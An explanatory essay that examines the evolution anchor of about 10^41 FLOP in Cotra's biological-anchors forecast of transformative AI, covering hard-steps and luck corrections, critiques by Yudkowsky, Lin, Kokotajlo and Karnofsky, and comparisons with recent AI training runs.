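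Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that birds and mammals evolved complex brain circuits separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) tracked how neurons develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits were very similar, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions of the brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares this with the wings of birds and bats. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) compared cell types and found that many of the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had diverged between birds and other animals.

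These results make it less likely that the circuits themselves depended on one lucky event, but birds still aren't fully independent evidence. Zaremba and her colleagues also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen signals, with mammals and reptiles. Another of the studies found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop. Quanta Magazine reports that experts still disagree about whether the findings vindicate Karten or Puelles.

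Octopuses avoid most of this problem because their brains are so different, but even they share neurons with humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems had already evolved in their common ancestor, and that they know of only one origin of nervous systems. They compare this to eyes, which evolved many times but always use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, inherited from a common ancestor. An equally obscure trait in the worm-like ancestor of humans and octopuses could have been essential to intelligence and very improbable.

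Animals that evolved intelligence separately could also have depended on the same lucky event. Older measurements of fossils suggest that the brains of land animals stopped growing relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs and started again only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If intelligence needed a disaster of the right size, ravens, elephants and humans all benefited from the same one. It is harder to see how this would explain the intelligence of octopuses.

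That leaves the gap between these animals and humans. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. A crow's brain might also be hard to extend much further, just as a chess program can beat every human player without being a useful starting point for general intelligence. Shulman concludes that one of three things is true: human intelligence evolves fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, getting from clever animals to humans was a hard step, or the ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend and humans evolved because of it.

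### Converting luck into computation

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil worried that the obvious correction for this, dividing the computation by the chance that it succeeds, had no upper limit and might make the estimate worthless. If the universe is infinite, humans would exist somewhere even if that chance were arbitrarily small.

John Schulman, an AI researcher (not the Shulman who wrote with Bostrom), replied that many separate runs are much less useful than one run of the same total length. A long run keeps the steps it has completed, while each new planet starts from nothing. Erdil then made the same point with the hard-steps model, in which the chance of completing N hard steps grows as the Nth power of the time available. With ten hard steps, doubling the number of planets doubles the chance of success, but doubling the length of one run multiplies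 it by 2^10, or about 1,000.

To get a number, Erdil needed to know how rarely planets succeed. He took an estimate from Hanson's model of civilisations that expand through space, in which roughly one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation. Intelligent life must be at least that common. Making up for a chance of 10^−20 requires a run about 10^(20/N) times as long:

| Hard steps | Extra orders of magnitude with one long run | Total, starting from 10^41 FLOP |
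|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 5×10^47 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2×10^44 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

Separate runs would need 20 extra orders of magnitude of computation, regardless of the number of steps. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Hanson's best guess is about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. They also report that Erdil settled on an adjustment of zero to six orders of magnitude, which puts the evolution anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

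The upper figure assumes that all the steps were about equally hard, which the timeline can't support. If they were, starting a rerun with neurons makes little difference, because each remaining step still needs the same extension. If they weren't, the hardest remaining step determines how long the run has to be. If nearly all of the 10^−20 came from the origin of life, a rerun would need no correction. If nearly all of it came from one step after the first neurons, the correction would be close to 20 orders of magnitude. Schulman's point would barely reduce it, since one long run is no better than many short ones when there is a single hard step.

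Erdil argues that the evolution of general intelligence involved zero hard steps, because the abilities that matter for it evolved within about the last 10 million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so these abilities evolved too quickly to be a hard step. With six hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a particular gap lasts less than 10 million years is about 1%. Erdil calculated that a hard step from apes to humans would imply about 100 hard steps in total, which fits neither the slow appearance of multicellular life nor the time Earth has left.

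This argument works if the step became possible only when apes appeared. But the model limits how long a step took to occur, not how recently it occurred. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago, and one would be enough to break the ceiling. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a step could have happened. Natural selection gradually improves most of the brain while some essential component remains crude. Then, by extraordinary luck, a far better version of that component appears, and selection quickly adapts the rest of the brain to it. If animals had the crude version long before there were apes, the better one could have taken hundreds of millions of years to appear and still have appeared recently. Erdil himself was unsure whether the argument from recent abilities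 succeeds.

Neither end of his range accounts for evolutionary dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily, but that few designs can be extended to human-level intelligence, and that the first design to evolve takes over the available niches. Planets where human-level intelligence evolved would then have ordinary-looking timelines, so we could not detect the problem from the dates of Earth's transitions. A longer run wouldn't help, because a world that started with the wrong design would stay stuck with it. A developer would have to start new worlds until one began with a good design. If only one in a million did, this would take 10^47 FLOP on average.

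## What the figure can support in a forecast

Luck is only one reason 10^41 FLOP might not be a ceiling. Forecasters who treat it as a ceiling rely on several separate claims, and critics tend to differ in which ones they dispute.

### The premises of the ceiling argument

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The count of about 10^41 FLOP covers everything that a rerun of evolution would have to compute.
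2. A rerun of that size would probably produce human-level intelligence.
3. Engineers could specify the search, including the possible designs and the tests.
4. They could finish it in a usable time.
5. Their best method takes no more computation than the rerun.

If all five are true, 10^41 FLOP is probably enough to train transformative AI.

| Premise | Who disputes it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
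| The count is complete | Sempere, meanderingmoose | Neurons need bodies and surroundings |
| The rerun would succeed | Shulman and Bostrom, Erdil | Evolution on Earth may have been lucky |
| Engineers could specify the search | Lin | Nobody knows which designs the search has to include |
| The search would finish in time | Byrnes | Each test of a new learning algorithm takes weeks or months |
| The best method takes no more computation | Machine learning researchers whom Cotra expected to disagree | Training may need far more computation than evolution used |

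The last premise follows from the others if engineers always choose the method that needs the least computation, because the rerun is one of their options. It matters separately because hardly anyone expects developers to rerun evolution. Most forecasters argue more directly that people can use computation at least as well as natural selection did, which doesn't require anyone to specify a rerun or wait for it to finish. But this argument still depends on whether the count is right and whether evolution was lucky, because engineers who match natural selection's efficiency would need 10^41 FLOP only if natural selection would typically need that much.

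Cotra argues in this direct way, and would count the evolution hypothesis as correct if any training run of about that size worked, whether or not it resembled evolution. For example, developers might train a model with a hundred times the activity she expected, train a smaller one on far more data than current trends suggest, or let a model grow during training as brains did over evolutionary history.

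Developers can't tell from a total in FLOP whether a rerun would finish in time. They can test all the animals in one generation at once, but each generation has to wait for the one before. Worden assumes 100 million generations. If a computer runs simulated worms a thousand times faster than real ones live, a two-week life takes about 20 minutes, and the whole search takes more than 3,000 years, however many processors the developers own. If they cut each test to three hours of simulated life, the search takes about 34 years.

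Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis has a milder version of the same problem. She expected the model would have to run thousands of times per second during training, compared with 0.1 to 10 times per second at human speed. With a thousandfold speed-up, a trial representing a year of experience takes about nine hours.

### How Cotra chose the weight

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor's 10% weight as the difference between two estimates. She thought there was about a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work with 2020 methods, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would.

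Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would gradually reduce the computation each hypothesis required, up to a limit.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3×10^29 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3×10^33 | 3×10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3×10^34 | 3×10^31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 10^34 |
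| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^41 | 10^36 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – |

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two years but fall by no more than about five orders of magnitude. It would reach that limit after about 17 halvings, or about 33 years. She took the final 10% to mean that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

Her 90% covers the whole evolution hypothesis, a distribution with half its probability above 10^41 FLOP. Counting only the lower half, the chance that 10^41 FLOP would be enough is about 85%.

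She was so confident partly because AI had already matched some animal abilities with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her estimate, animals' nervous systems together perform that much in less than a second, so if human methods were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. This supports her view, although it compares one narrow skill with everything an animal has to do to survive.

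Cotra also argued that experts who are pessimistic about machine learning have rarely considered training runs almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could afford. That is a reason to discount their pessimism, but not evidence that such a run would work.

She thought others could reasonably choose quite different numbers. She could accept 75% instead of 90% for the evolution hypothesis or one requiring less computation, and about a third instead of 80% for the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation. Someone who chose both lower numbers would give the evolution anchor a weight of about 42%.

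### What moving the anchor does to the forecast

A simplified version of Cotra's mixture shows how much the anchor's position matters. Suppose each of the six hypotheses is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred on its 2020 median, with a standard deviation of four. Her real distributions vary in width, and some are lopsided. The table shows the effect of dropping the evolution anchor, or of raising it by six orders of magnitude, the most that Erdil's correction for luck would add.

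| Change to the evolution anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10^35.2 | 80% |
| Raised to 10^47 | 10^35.3 | 75% |
| Lowered to 10^35 | 10^34.6 | 84% |
| Dropped, and the other weights scaled up | 10^34.5 | 83% |
| Dropped, and its weight moved to "none of these" | 10^35.3 | 75% |

The median never moves by more than 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about 15 months if effective compute (hardware growth combined with better algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year. Cutting the anchor's weight to 3%, as Hobbhahn did, would shift the median even less than dropping it.

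The median is so stable because Cotra puts equal weight on either side of the medium horizon. The hypotheses below it add up to 35%, and so do the long horizon, the evolution anchor and the final 10%. The weight of an anchor far above the middle affects the median much more than its exact position does.

This stability disappears with the more pessimistic weights. They give 42% to the evolution anchor, 33% to the hypotheses that require less compute, and 25% to "none of these", which puts the median requirement at about 10^40.7 FLOP. Raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude then raises the median to about 10^46.1, which would delay the forecast date by roughly ten years at the same rate of growth. The disputes about worms, environments and luck therefore matter a great deal to someone with those weights.

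The anchor also affects late dates more than the median. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gives transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. Her projections imply about a 50% chance this century if the evolution hypothesis is correct, so the anchor contributes about five percentage points to the figure for 2100. A requirement a million times higher would remove most of those five points, and one a million times lower would raise the contribution to nearly ten.

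### Karnofsky's bounds on the date

Karnofsky uses these late dates in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with many critics that Cotra's method leaves out important factors. It treats computation as the only major obstacle, although developers may also struggle to find training data or to give a model enough attempts at a hard task. It also assumes one enormous training run, whereas he expects many narrow systems to become gradually more general. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's method isn't meant to be comprehensive.

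For these reasons, Karnofsky uses the method to judge which forecasts would be hard to defend.

| Date | His probability of transformative AI by then | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

The evolution figure matters mostly to the last row. By 2100, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford to run as many operations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky would be "significantly surprised" if they had not built transformative AI by then. But he also relies on researchers having 80 years to find better algorithms and collect data, longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote.

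Relying on both makes the bound more robust, because researchers might still find another way to build transformative AI if 10^41 FLOP turned out to be too little for a rerun of evolution. Combining them also makes it hard to tell how much the evolution figure contributes, since someone could expect transformative AI by 2100 just from the pace of research. The bound is also loose, since a probability of only 40% for transformative AI this century is still within the range he finds reasonable.

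### Yudkowsky's case against the comparison

Yudkowsky thinks the figure has no use in a forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an unnamed character from about 2006 adds up the computation done by all brains before modern humans and gets 10^43 operations, though Yudkowsky notes that he has forgotten the exact number. The character concludes that AGI isn't coming soon.

Yudkowsky replies that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and Yudkowsky expects that if they knew more, they would find comparing operations just as useless.

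The analogy is weaker than it looks, because developers have found that models improve fairly regularly with more training computation, while extra power helps mainly by allowing more computation. This gives some reason to expect the amount of computation to matter. But the regularity holds among models trained in similar ways, and it doesn't show how many operations of gradient descent are worth one operation of natural selection. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate.

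Yudkowsky also objects to treating errors in either direction as equally likely. In 2006, anyone could have predicted that researchers would find a method that needed less computation than repeating the history of life, even though few could have predicted that gradient descent would become the leading method. Knowledge of how to build AI accumulates, so the minimum computation required by known methods tends to fall. Cotra's allowance for better algorithms accounts for some of this decline, but Yudkowsky expected developers to switch to different methods instead of making the same ones more efficient.

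This second objection is compatible with a ceiling, as long as the method behind the ceiling would work. Yudkowsky doubted that too, because he suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Five years later, Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the trends linking computation to performance have mostly held, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. The biggest change it identifies is that models began using extra computation while answering a question in about 2024.

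### Lin's objection about the search space

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* questions whether engineers could set up the search at all. To repeat evolution, they would have to define a space of possible designs that contains a generally intelligent one and that a program can search efficiently. They may exclude some essential feature of brains that nobody has described if they define the space too narrowly, but if it is too broad, the search may never find that feature, even with a thousand times as much computation as Cotra's total.

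Chemistry and physics determined which organisms were possible on Earth, but a programmer has to choose the rules that determine which designs a program can represent. The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that the programmer's rules allow intelligence, and more computation can't produce a design that the program is unable to represent.

In the discussion after the review, a reader expressed the disagreement as probabilities. Lin thought it about 50% likely that the brain has an essential ingredient that current algorithms lack and that an imitation of evolution would miss. Cotra put this at about 10%, and the reader thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted the description and replied that this one probability might matter more than the rest of the calculation.

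The simplified mixture supports her. If the probability that none of the hypotheses works rises from 10% to 50%, and the six anchors share the rest in their original proportions, the chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough falls from 80% to 44%. The chance then cannot exceed 50% with any amount of computation. Moving the evolution anchor by six orders of magnitude changed the chance for 10^41 FLOP by only about five percentage points. Ahuja and Schmidt list Lin's objection among those that would raise the estimate, but they don't give a number for it.

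Neither side had strong evidence for its number. Lin described her arguments as preliminary and hoped for more work on the question. The reader pointed to the history of AI progress. That argument has become stronger since 2022 because models have kept improving without any obvious need for a missing ingredient from the brain. But this improvement doesn't prove that nothing essential is missing, and it is evidence about neural networks, not about whether anyone could specify a rerun of evolution.

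### How to spread probability below a ceiling

Kokotajlo accepts the evolution figure as a loose upper limit but thinks forecasters often misuse it. An upper limit restricts where the probability can lie, but it is not a reason to put a large share of the probability near the limit.

His thought experiment *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* applies this idea to a smaller number. He asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") more computation. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so he is considering runs of about 10^35 FLOP, a million times less than the evolution anchor. Anyone who is confident that such a run would produce transformative AI has to spread that confidence over the amounts of computation up to 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo thinks it would be overconfident to put most of it in the last few orders of magnitude,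 because that would require knowing that much smaller runs will fail.

The simplest approach is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude. There are 18 between 10^23 and 10^41 FLOP, so someone who is 90% sure of the ceiling would give each 5%. The first four, which developers will reach soonest, would then get 20%. They would get 15% with a ceiling of 10^47 FLOP and about 10% with a ceiling of 10^60. On this approach, correcting the evolution figure changes near-term forecasts noticeably, but only in inverse proportion to the number of orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

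A forecast can put more probability just below the ceiling than far below it. Programmers often find ways to run a method with a tenth of the computation, so learning that 10^41 FLOP is enough is a good reason to suspect that 10^40 is too. Savings of ten or twenty orders of magnitude usually come from a completely different method, and the amount of computation the old method needed is a poor guide to how much the new one will need.

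Sorting a list illustrates both points. Twenty items can be arranged in about 2×10^18 orders, and checking every order is a slow but certain way to sort them. Good sorting methods need fewer than 100 comparisons. Someone who knew only the slow method and spread their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude up to 2×10^18 would have given about 11% to the range below 100. That is a reasonable hedge without other information, but it isn't a prediction, and the slow method doesn't indicate how many comparisons a good method needs.

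The two methods may also be unrelated. Neural networks could stop improving at 10^30 FLOP even if a simulation of evolution would succeed at 10^41. In that case the ceiling would be correct but would not help forecast training runs in the next few decades. An even spread is most useful to someone who would otherwise treat a requirement of 10^80 FLOP as a serious possibility. People who have studied how models improve with scale have better evidence about the lower part of the range, so the evolution figure should change their estimates much less.

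### Why the dates came out late

Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but the anchors were not the main reason. The retrospective uses John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold, because developers had about 3.6 times as much physical computing power each year and used it about three times as efficiently. (The number 3.6 appears in both places, once for effective compute and once for physical compute alone.)

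Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra expected an improvement of about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers had been able to work directly on the image test but could not yet work directly on transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like AlexNet's.

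This error partly supports another of Yudkowsky's complaints. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that Cotra's rate implied that researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with only about 50 times as much computation, which he found implausible. At the recent pace of threefold improvement each year, the factor over those 15 years would be about 14 million. Nobody knows whether that pace goes back to 2006, but the difference shows how much depended on the assumed rate.

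The simplified mixture's median of 10^35.2 FLOP is about twelve orders of magnitude above the 2020 starting point of 10^23. By a simple calculation, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold by about 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives about 2033. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she capped the total gain from better algorithms. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

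The retrospective also finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on the medium-horizon hypothesis, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as the full mixture. Alexander isn't sure whether this shows that averaging many anchors works or was luck. The cancellation depended on Cotra putting as much weight above the medium-horizon hypothesis as below it, and she chose those weights largely by judgement. The retrospective misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but this doesn't affect its conclusions.

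## How the figure compares with real AI training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest documented AI training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2×10^14 times larger. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's animals match the run's total computation in 50 seconds.

### Training runs in evolutionary time

Dividing a run's total by 10^25 FLOP/s gives the time that animals' nervous systems would take to do as much.

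| Computation | Total FLOP | Time at evolution's rate | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds | 18 |
| One human brain from birth to 32 | 10^24 | 0.1 seconds | 17 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 10^26 | 10 seconds | 15 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5×10^26 | 50 seconds | 14.3 |
| A somewhat larger run | 10^27 | 100 seconds | 14 |
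| Largest known AI data centre, running for a year | 1.2×10^28 | 20 minutes | 12.9 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 320 million years | 0 |

The limit for Claude comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Claude's developer, Anthropic. He said that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest models may have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run might use 1.5×10^27 FLOP, which equals two and a half minutes of evolution.

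Runs larger than Grok 4's may already have taken place. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but its data cover only publicly known models. A secret run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would still equal less than an hour and a half of evolution's computation.

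Comparing a single training run with all of evolution also understates the computation behind AI, because evolution's total includes every failed design, while a training run's total excludes the experiments that came before it. The table's figure for the largest data centre is a generous allowance for those experiments. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It also estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, which works out at 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. At that speed, the data centre would perform 1.2×10^28 FLOP in a year and take about 8 trillion years to reach 10^41.

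Training Grok 4 also used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the same efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the top of the Earth's atmosphere in about 40,000 years.

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would pass 10^35 FLOP about 12 years after Grok 4 and reach 10^41 FLOP after about 20. Ho and Erdil expect runs to need radically different hardware at 10^35 FLOP. Individual runs may not keep growing, however. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, because algorithms are improving so quickly. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, artificial training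 data and reinforcement learning.

### What Cotra concluded from AlphaStar

Cotra argued that evolution's total overstates the computation AI training needs. AlphaStar's training used only as much computation as evolution performed in a fraction of a second, and by that measure the program should have been no more capable than an early jellyfish. She also noted that AI had partly matched animals at recognising objects and controlling movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, with vastly less computation than evolution used.

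The conversion into seconds exaggerates the contrast slightly, because natural selection needs at least one animal's lifetime to achieve anything. It is fairer to compare a training run with the computation evolution had done by the time a similar skill appeared. But even a skill that appeared 1% of the way through, a few million years after the first neurons, took evolution 10^39 FLOP, which is 10^16 times what AlphaStar used. Comparing a program with a jellyfish rather than a monkey therefore makes little difference to the size of the gap.

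Comparing the sizes of models and brains gave a more believable result than going by evolutionary time, which would have suggested that the models of 2020 were about as capable as jellyfish. Based on size, Cotra expected them to be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she thought this roughly matched what people saw.

AlphaStar is an imperfect example because it began by imitating recorded games between people, so some of its skill came from human players. This reliance on human data matters much more for language models.

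### What models can do with this much training

AI abilities have since moved far beyond computer games. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The volunteers who maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, though no defenders were responding (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

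Nobody has published the training compute of these models. If they used 10^27 FLOP, they would be 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. If they used the largest known data centre for a full year, they would still be almost 13 below. If the computation needed for such abilities followed a bell curve centred on 10^41 FLOP, with the standard deviation of five orders of magnitude that Cotra used, the chance that 10^27 FLOP would be enough would be about 0.3%. Cotra's own curve leans towards lower values, which would raise the chance somewhat but leave it small.

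This is strong evidence against 10^41 FLOP as a central estimate for advanced mathematics, hacking or day-long programming tasks, but not against it as a ceiling, since a ceiling allows for far less computation being enough.

### Whether evolution's work arrives with the data

The most serious reply is that these models learned mainly from text written by people with evolved and educated brains. A published proof records the result of a search by a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and that teachers then trained in centuries of earlier mathematics. A model that learns to predict the proof gains part of what this process achieved without repeating it. Grok 4's 50 seconds would then be only the last stage of a much larger computation. Similarly, a factory can copy a drug for pennies a pill, but that price doesn't include the cost of discovering the drug.

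Grok 4's training relied on human writing. A civilisation with our computers but no writing could not have trained it with 5×10^26 FLOP, and it is hard to say how much computation it would have needed. The success of language models therefore doesn't show that natural selection was wasteful, or that someone could rerun evolution from the first neurons with 10^27 FLOP.

The computation evolution used to produce human brains should not be added to a training run's total, even though those brains wrote the training text. Forecasters want to know how much computation a developer has to perform, and developers already have the text. Cotra explicitly granted developers the data and environments they needed when she estimated the chance that each hypothesis would work. Adding evolution's computation would also imply that pocket calculators took 10^41 FLOP to develop, since evolved brains designed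 them. Inherited data explains why developers need so much less computation than evolution used, and it is no reason to raise the estimate of what they need.

The reply is stronger as a prediction. If models do well only where people have already written down the answers, they should stop improving near the limits of human knowledge. Going further might require a search more like evolution's.

Some evidence goes against this. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any training text, although Alpöge guided the work until near the end. Go programs had already become highly skilled through self-play, without any human games to copy. Practice has also added a great deal to what language models learn from text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, where lower is better, measures how well a model compresses text before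 it is trained with reinforcement learning to solve science problems and write code. The table gives figures that 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 learned almost equally well from text, so most of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 must come from later training. GPT-4.5 learned from text better than all three but scored below o1 and o3. Training on text still mattered, because reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

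Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to this kind of practice because a computer can check a proof or run a program immediately. The prediction could still hold for work that people have rarely described in writing and that takes years to judge, such as building an organisation. Even there, a developer would start with a model that can read, plan and write code, so there would be much less left to search for than evolution had.

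### The 2025 debate over pretraining and evolution

Two researchers disagreed in 2025 about what models gain from human text. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, as animals do. He expected systems that learn continually from experience to overtake models built on human text.

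Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from scratch either. A newborn zebra stands and follows its mother too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution" because developers can't rerun evolution, but they can use text to give a model a reasonable starting point before it begins to practise.

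Karpathy accepts that models inherit something from evolved brains, but his comparison is evidence against using 10^41 FLOP as an estimate of training compute. If pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution, it takes about 10^14 times less computation than evolution did.

Sutton wants researchers to design a system that learns from its own experience, as a young animal does. That is closer to the lifetime anchor, though researchers would also have to invent the learning method. Sutton's view could still imply a larger computing requirement, because text might turn out to be a dead end, but a developer would need something like evolution's total only if people couldn't invent the method and had to search for it blindly.

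### How much experience a skill takes

People learn from far less experience than models do, which is the best evidence that AI training still lacks something evolution produced. Cotra calculated that AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of StarCraft, and OpenAI Five on 200 lifetimes of the game Dota 2. AlphaStar had nearly 300,000 times as much experience as a professional StarCraft player who has practised for 10,000 hours.

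Language models in 2026 seem to have a similar disadvantage. Nesov guesses in backslashN's thread, based on Anthropic's announcement, that the company's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) and trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in total. At the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, a person would need about 9,000 lifetimes to read that many. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, so by this estimate the models trained on about 200,000 times as much text.

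Under the same guesses, and at six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 7×10^25 FLOP. A model of that size that could learn as much from a child's 100 million words would need only about 4×10^20 FLOP. So if the main ability evolution gave people was learning language from little data, developers have made up for models' lack of it with about five orders of magnitude more computation. Training still used 15 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor.

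The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from its 27 trillion tokens. Pretraining also has to provide what humans get from both evolution and schooling. Afterwards, a model can often learn a new task from written instructions or a few examples, much as an adult does.

Nobody knows exactly why people learn so quickly. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes one idea, that the genome's small size forces animals to adapt instead of relying on stored skills. The experiments by Zador and his colleagues don't yet support this idea, because their compressed networks started with more skill but usually learned no faster.

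Extra data can make up for slow learning only where that data exists. Text is plentiful, but few records show in detail how someone learned a difficult job over several years. If a model had to practise such skills from beginning to end, each trial would take a great deal of computation. The total computation would depend on how far skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

Cotra illustrated this with a formula. A fraction q of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, up to tasks that last 32 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average trial from about 15 minutes to about 4.4 years, and training then takes roughly 150,000 times as much computation.

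Progress since 2020 favours the higher value. Models learned to do tasks that take people hours, even though much of their training consisted of predicting the next token. Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis, in which a typical trial lasts about nine hours, put the requirement at 3×10^34 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude above the computation used to train Grok 4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also doubts that AGI will need practice on years-long tasks, since people can usually divide long projects into shorter ones. Jobs that people can't divide this way are the most likely to need computation on the scale of the higher anchors.

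### Whether transformative AI has to arrive first

Defenders of the evolution anchor can also reply that Cotra used it to forecast transformative AI, not AI that can prove theorems. She expected transformative AI to raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Growth has not accelerated like that, so no training run has yet shown how much computation transformative AI requires.

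This defence is correct, and by Cotra's own method it makes the evolution anchor slightly more likely. In 2020 she ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted those up to 10^27, reasoning that some company would already have built transformative AI if it took so little computation. The same reasoning could now start from Grok 4. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its 5×10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods.

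In the simplified mixture of six bell curves, ruling out everything below 10^29 FLOP removes about 60% of the probability under the lifetime anchor, a third under the short-horizon hypothesis, and almost none under the evolution anchor. The evolution anchor's weight in the mixture therefore rises from 10% to about 12%.

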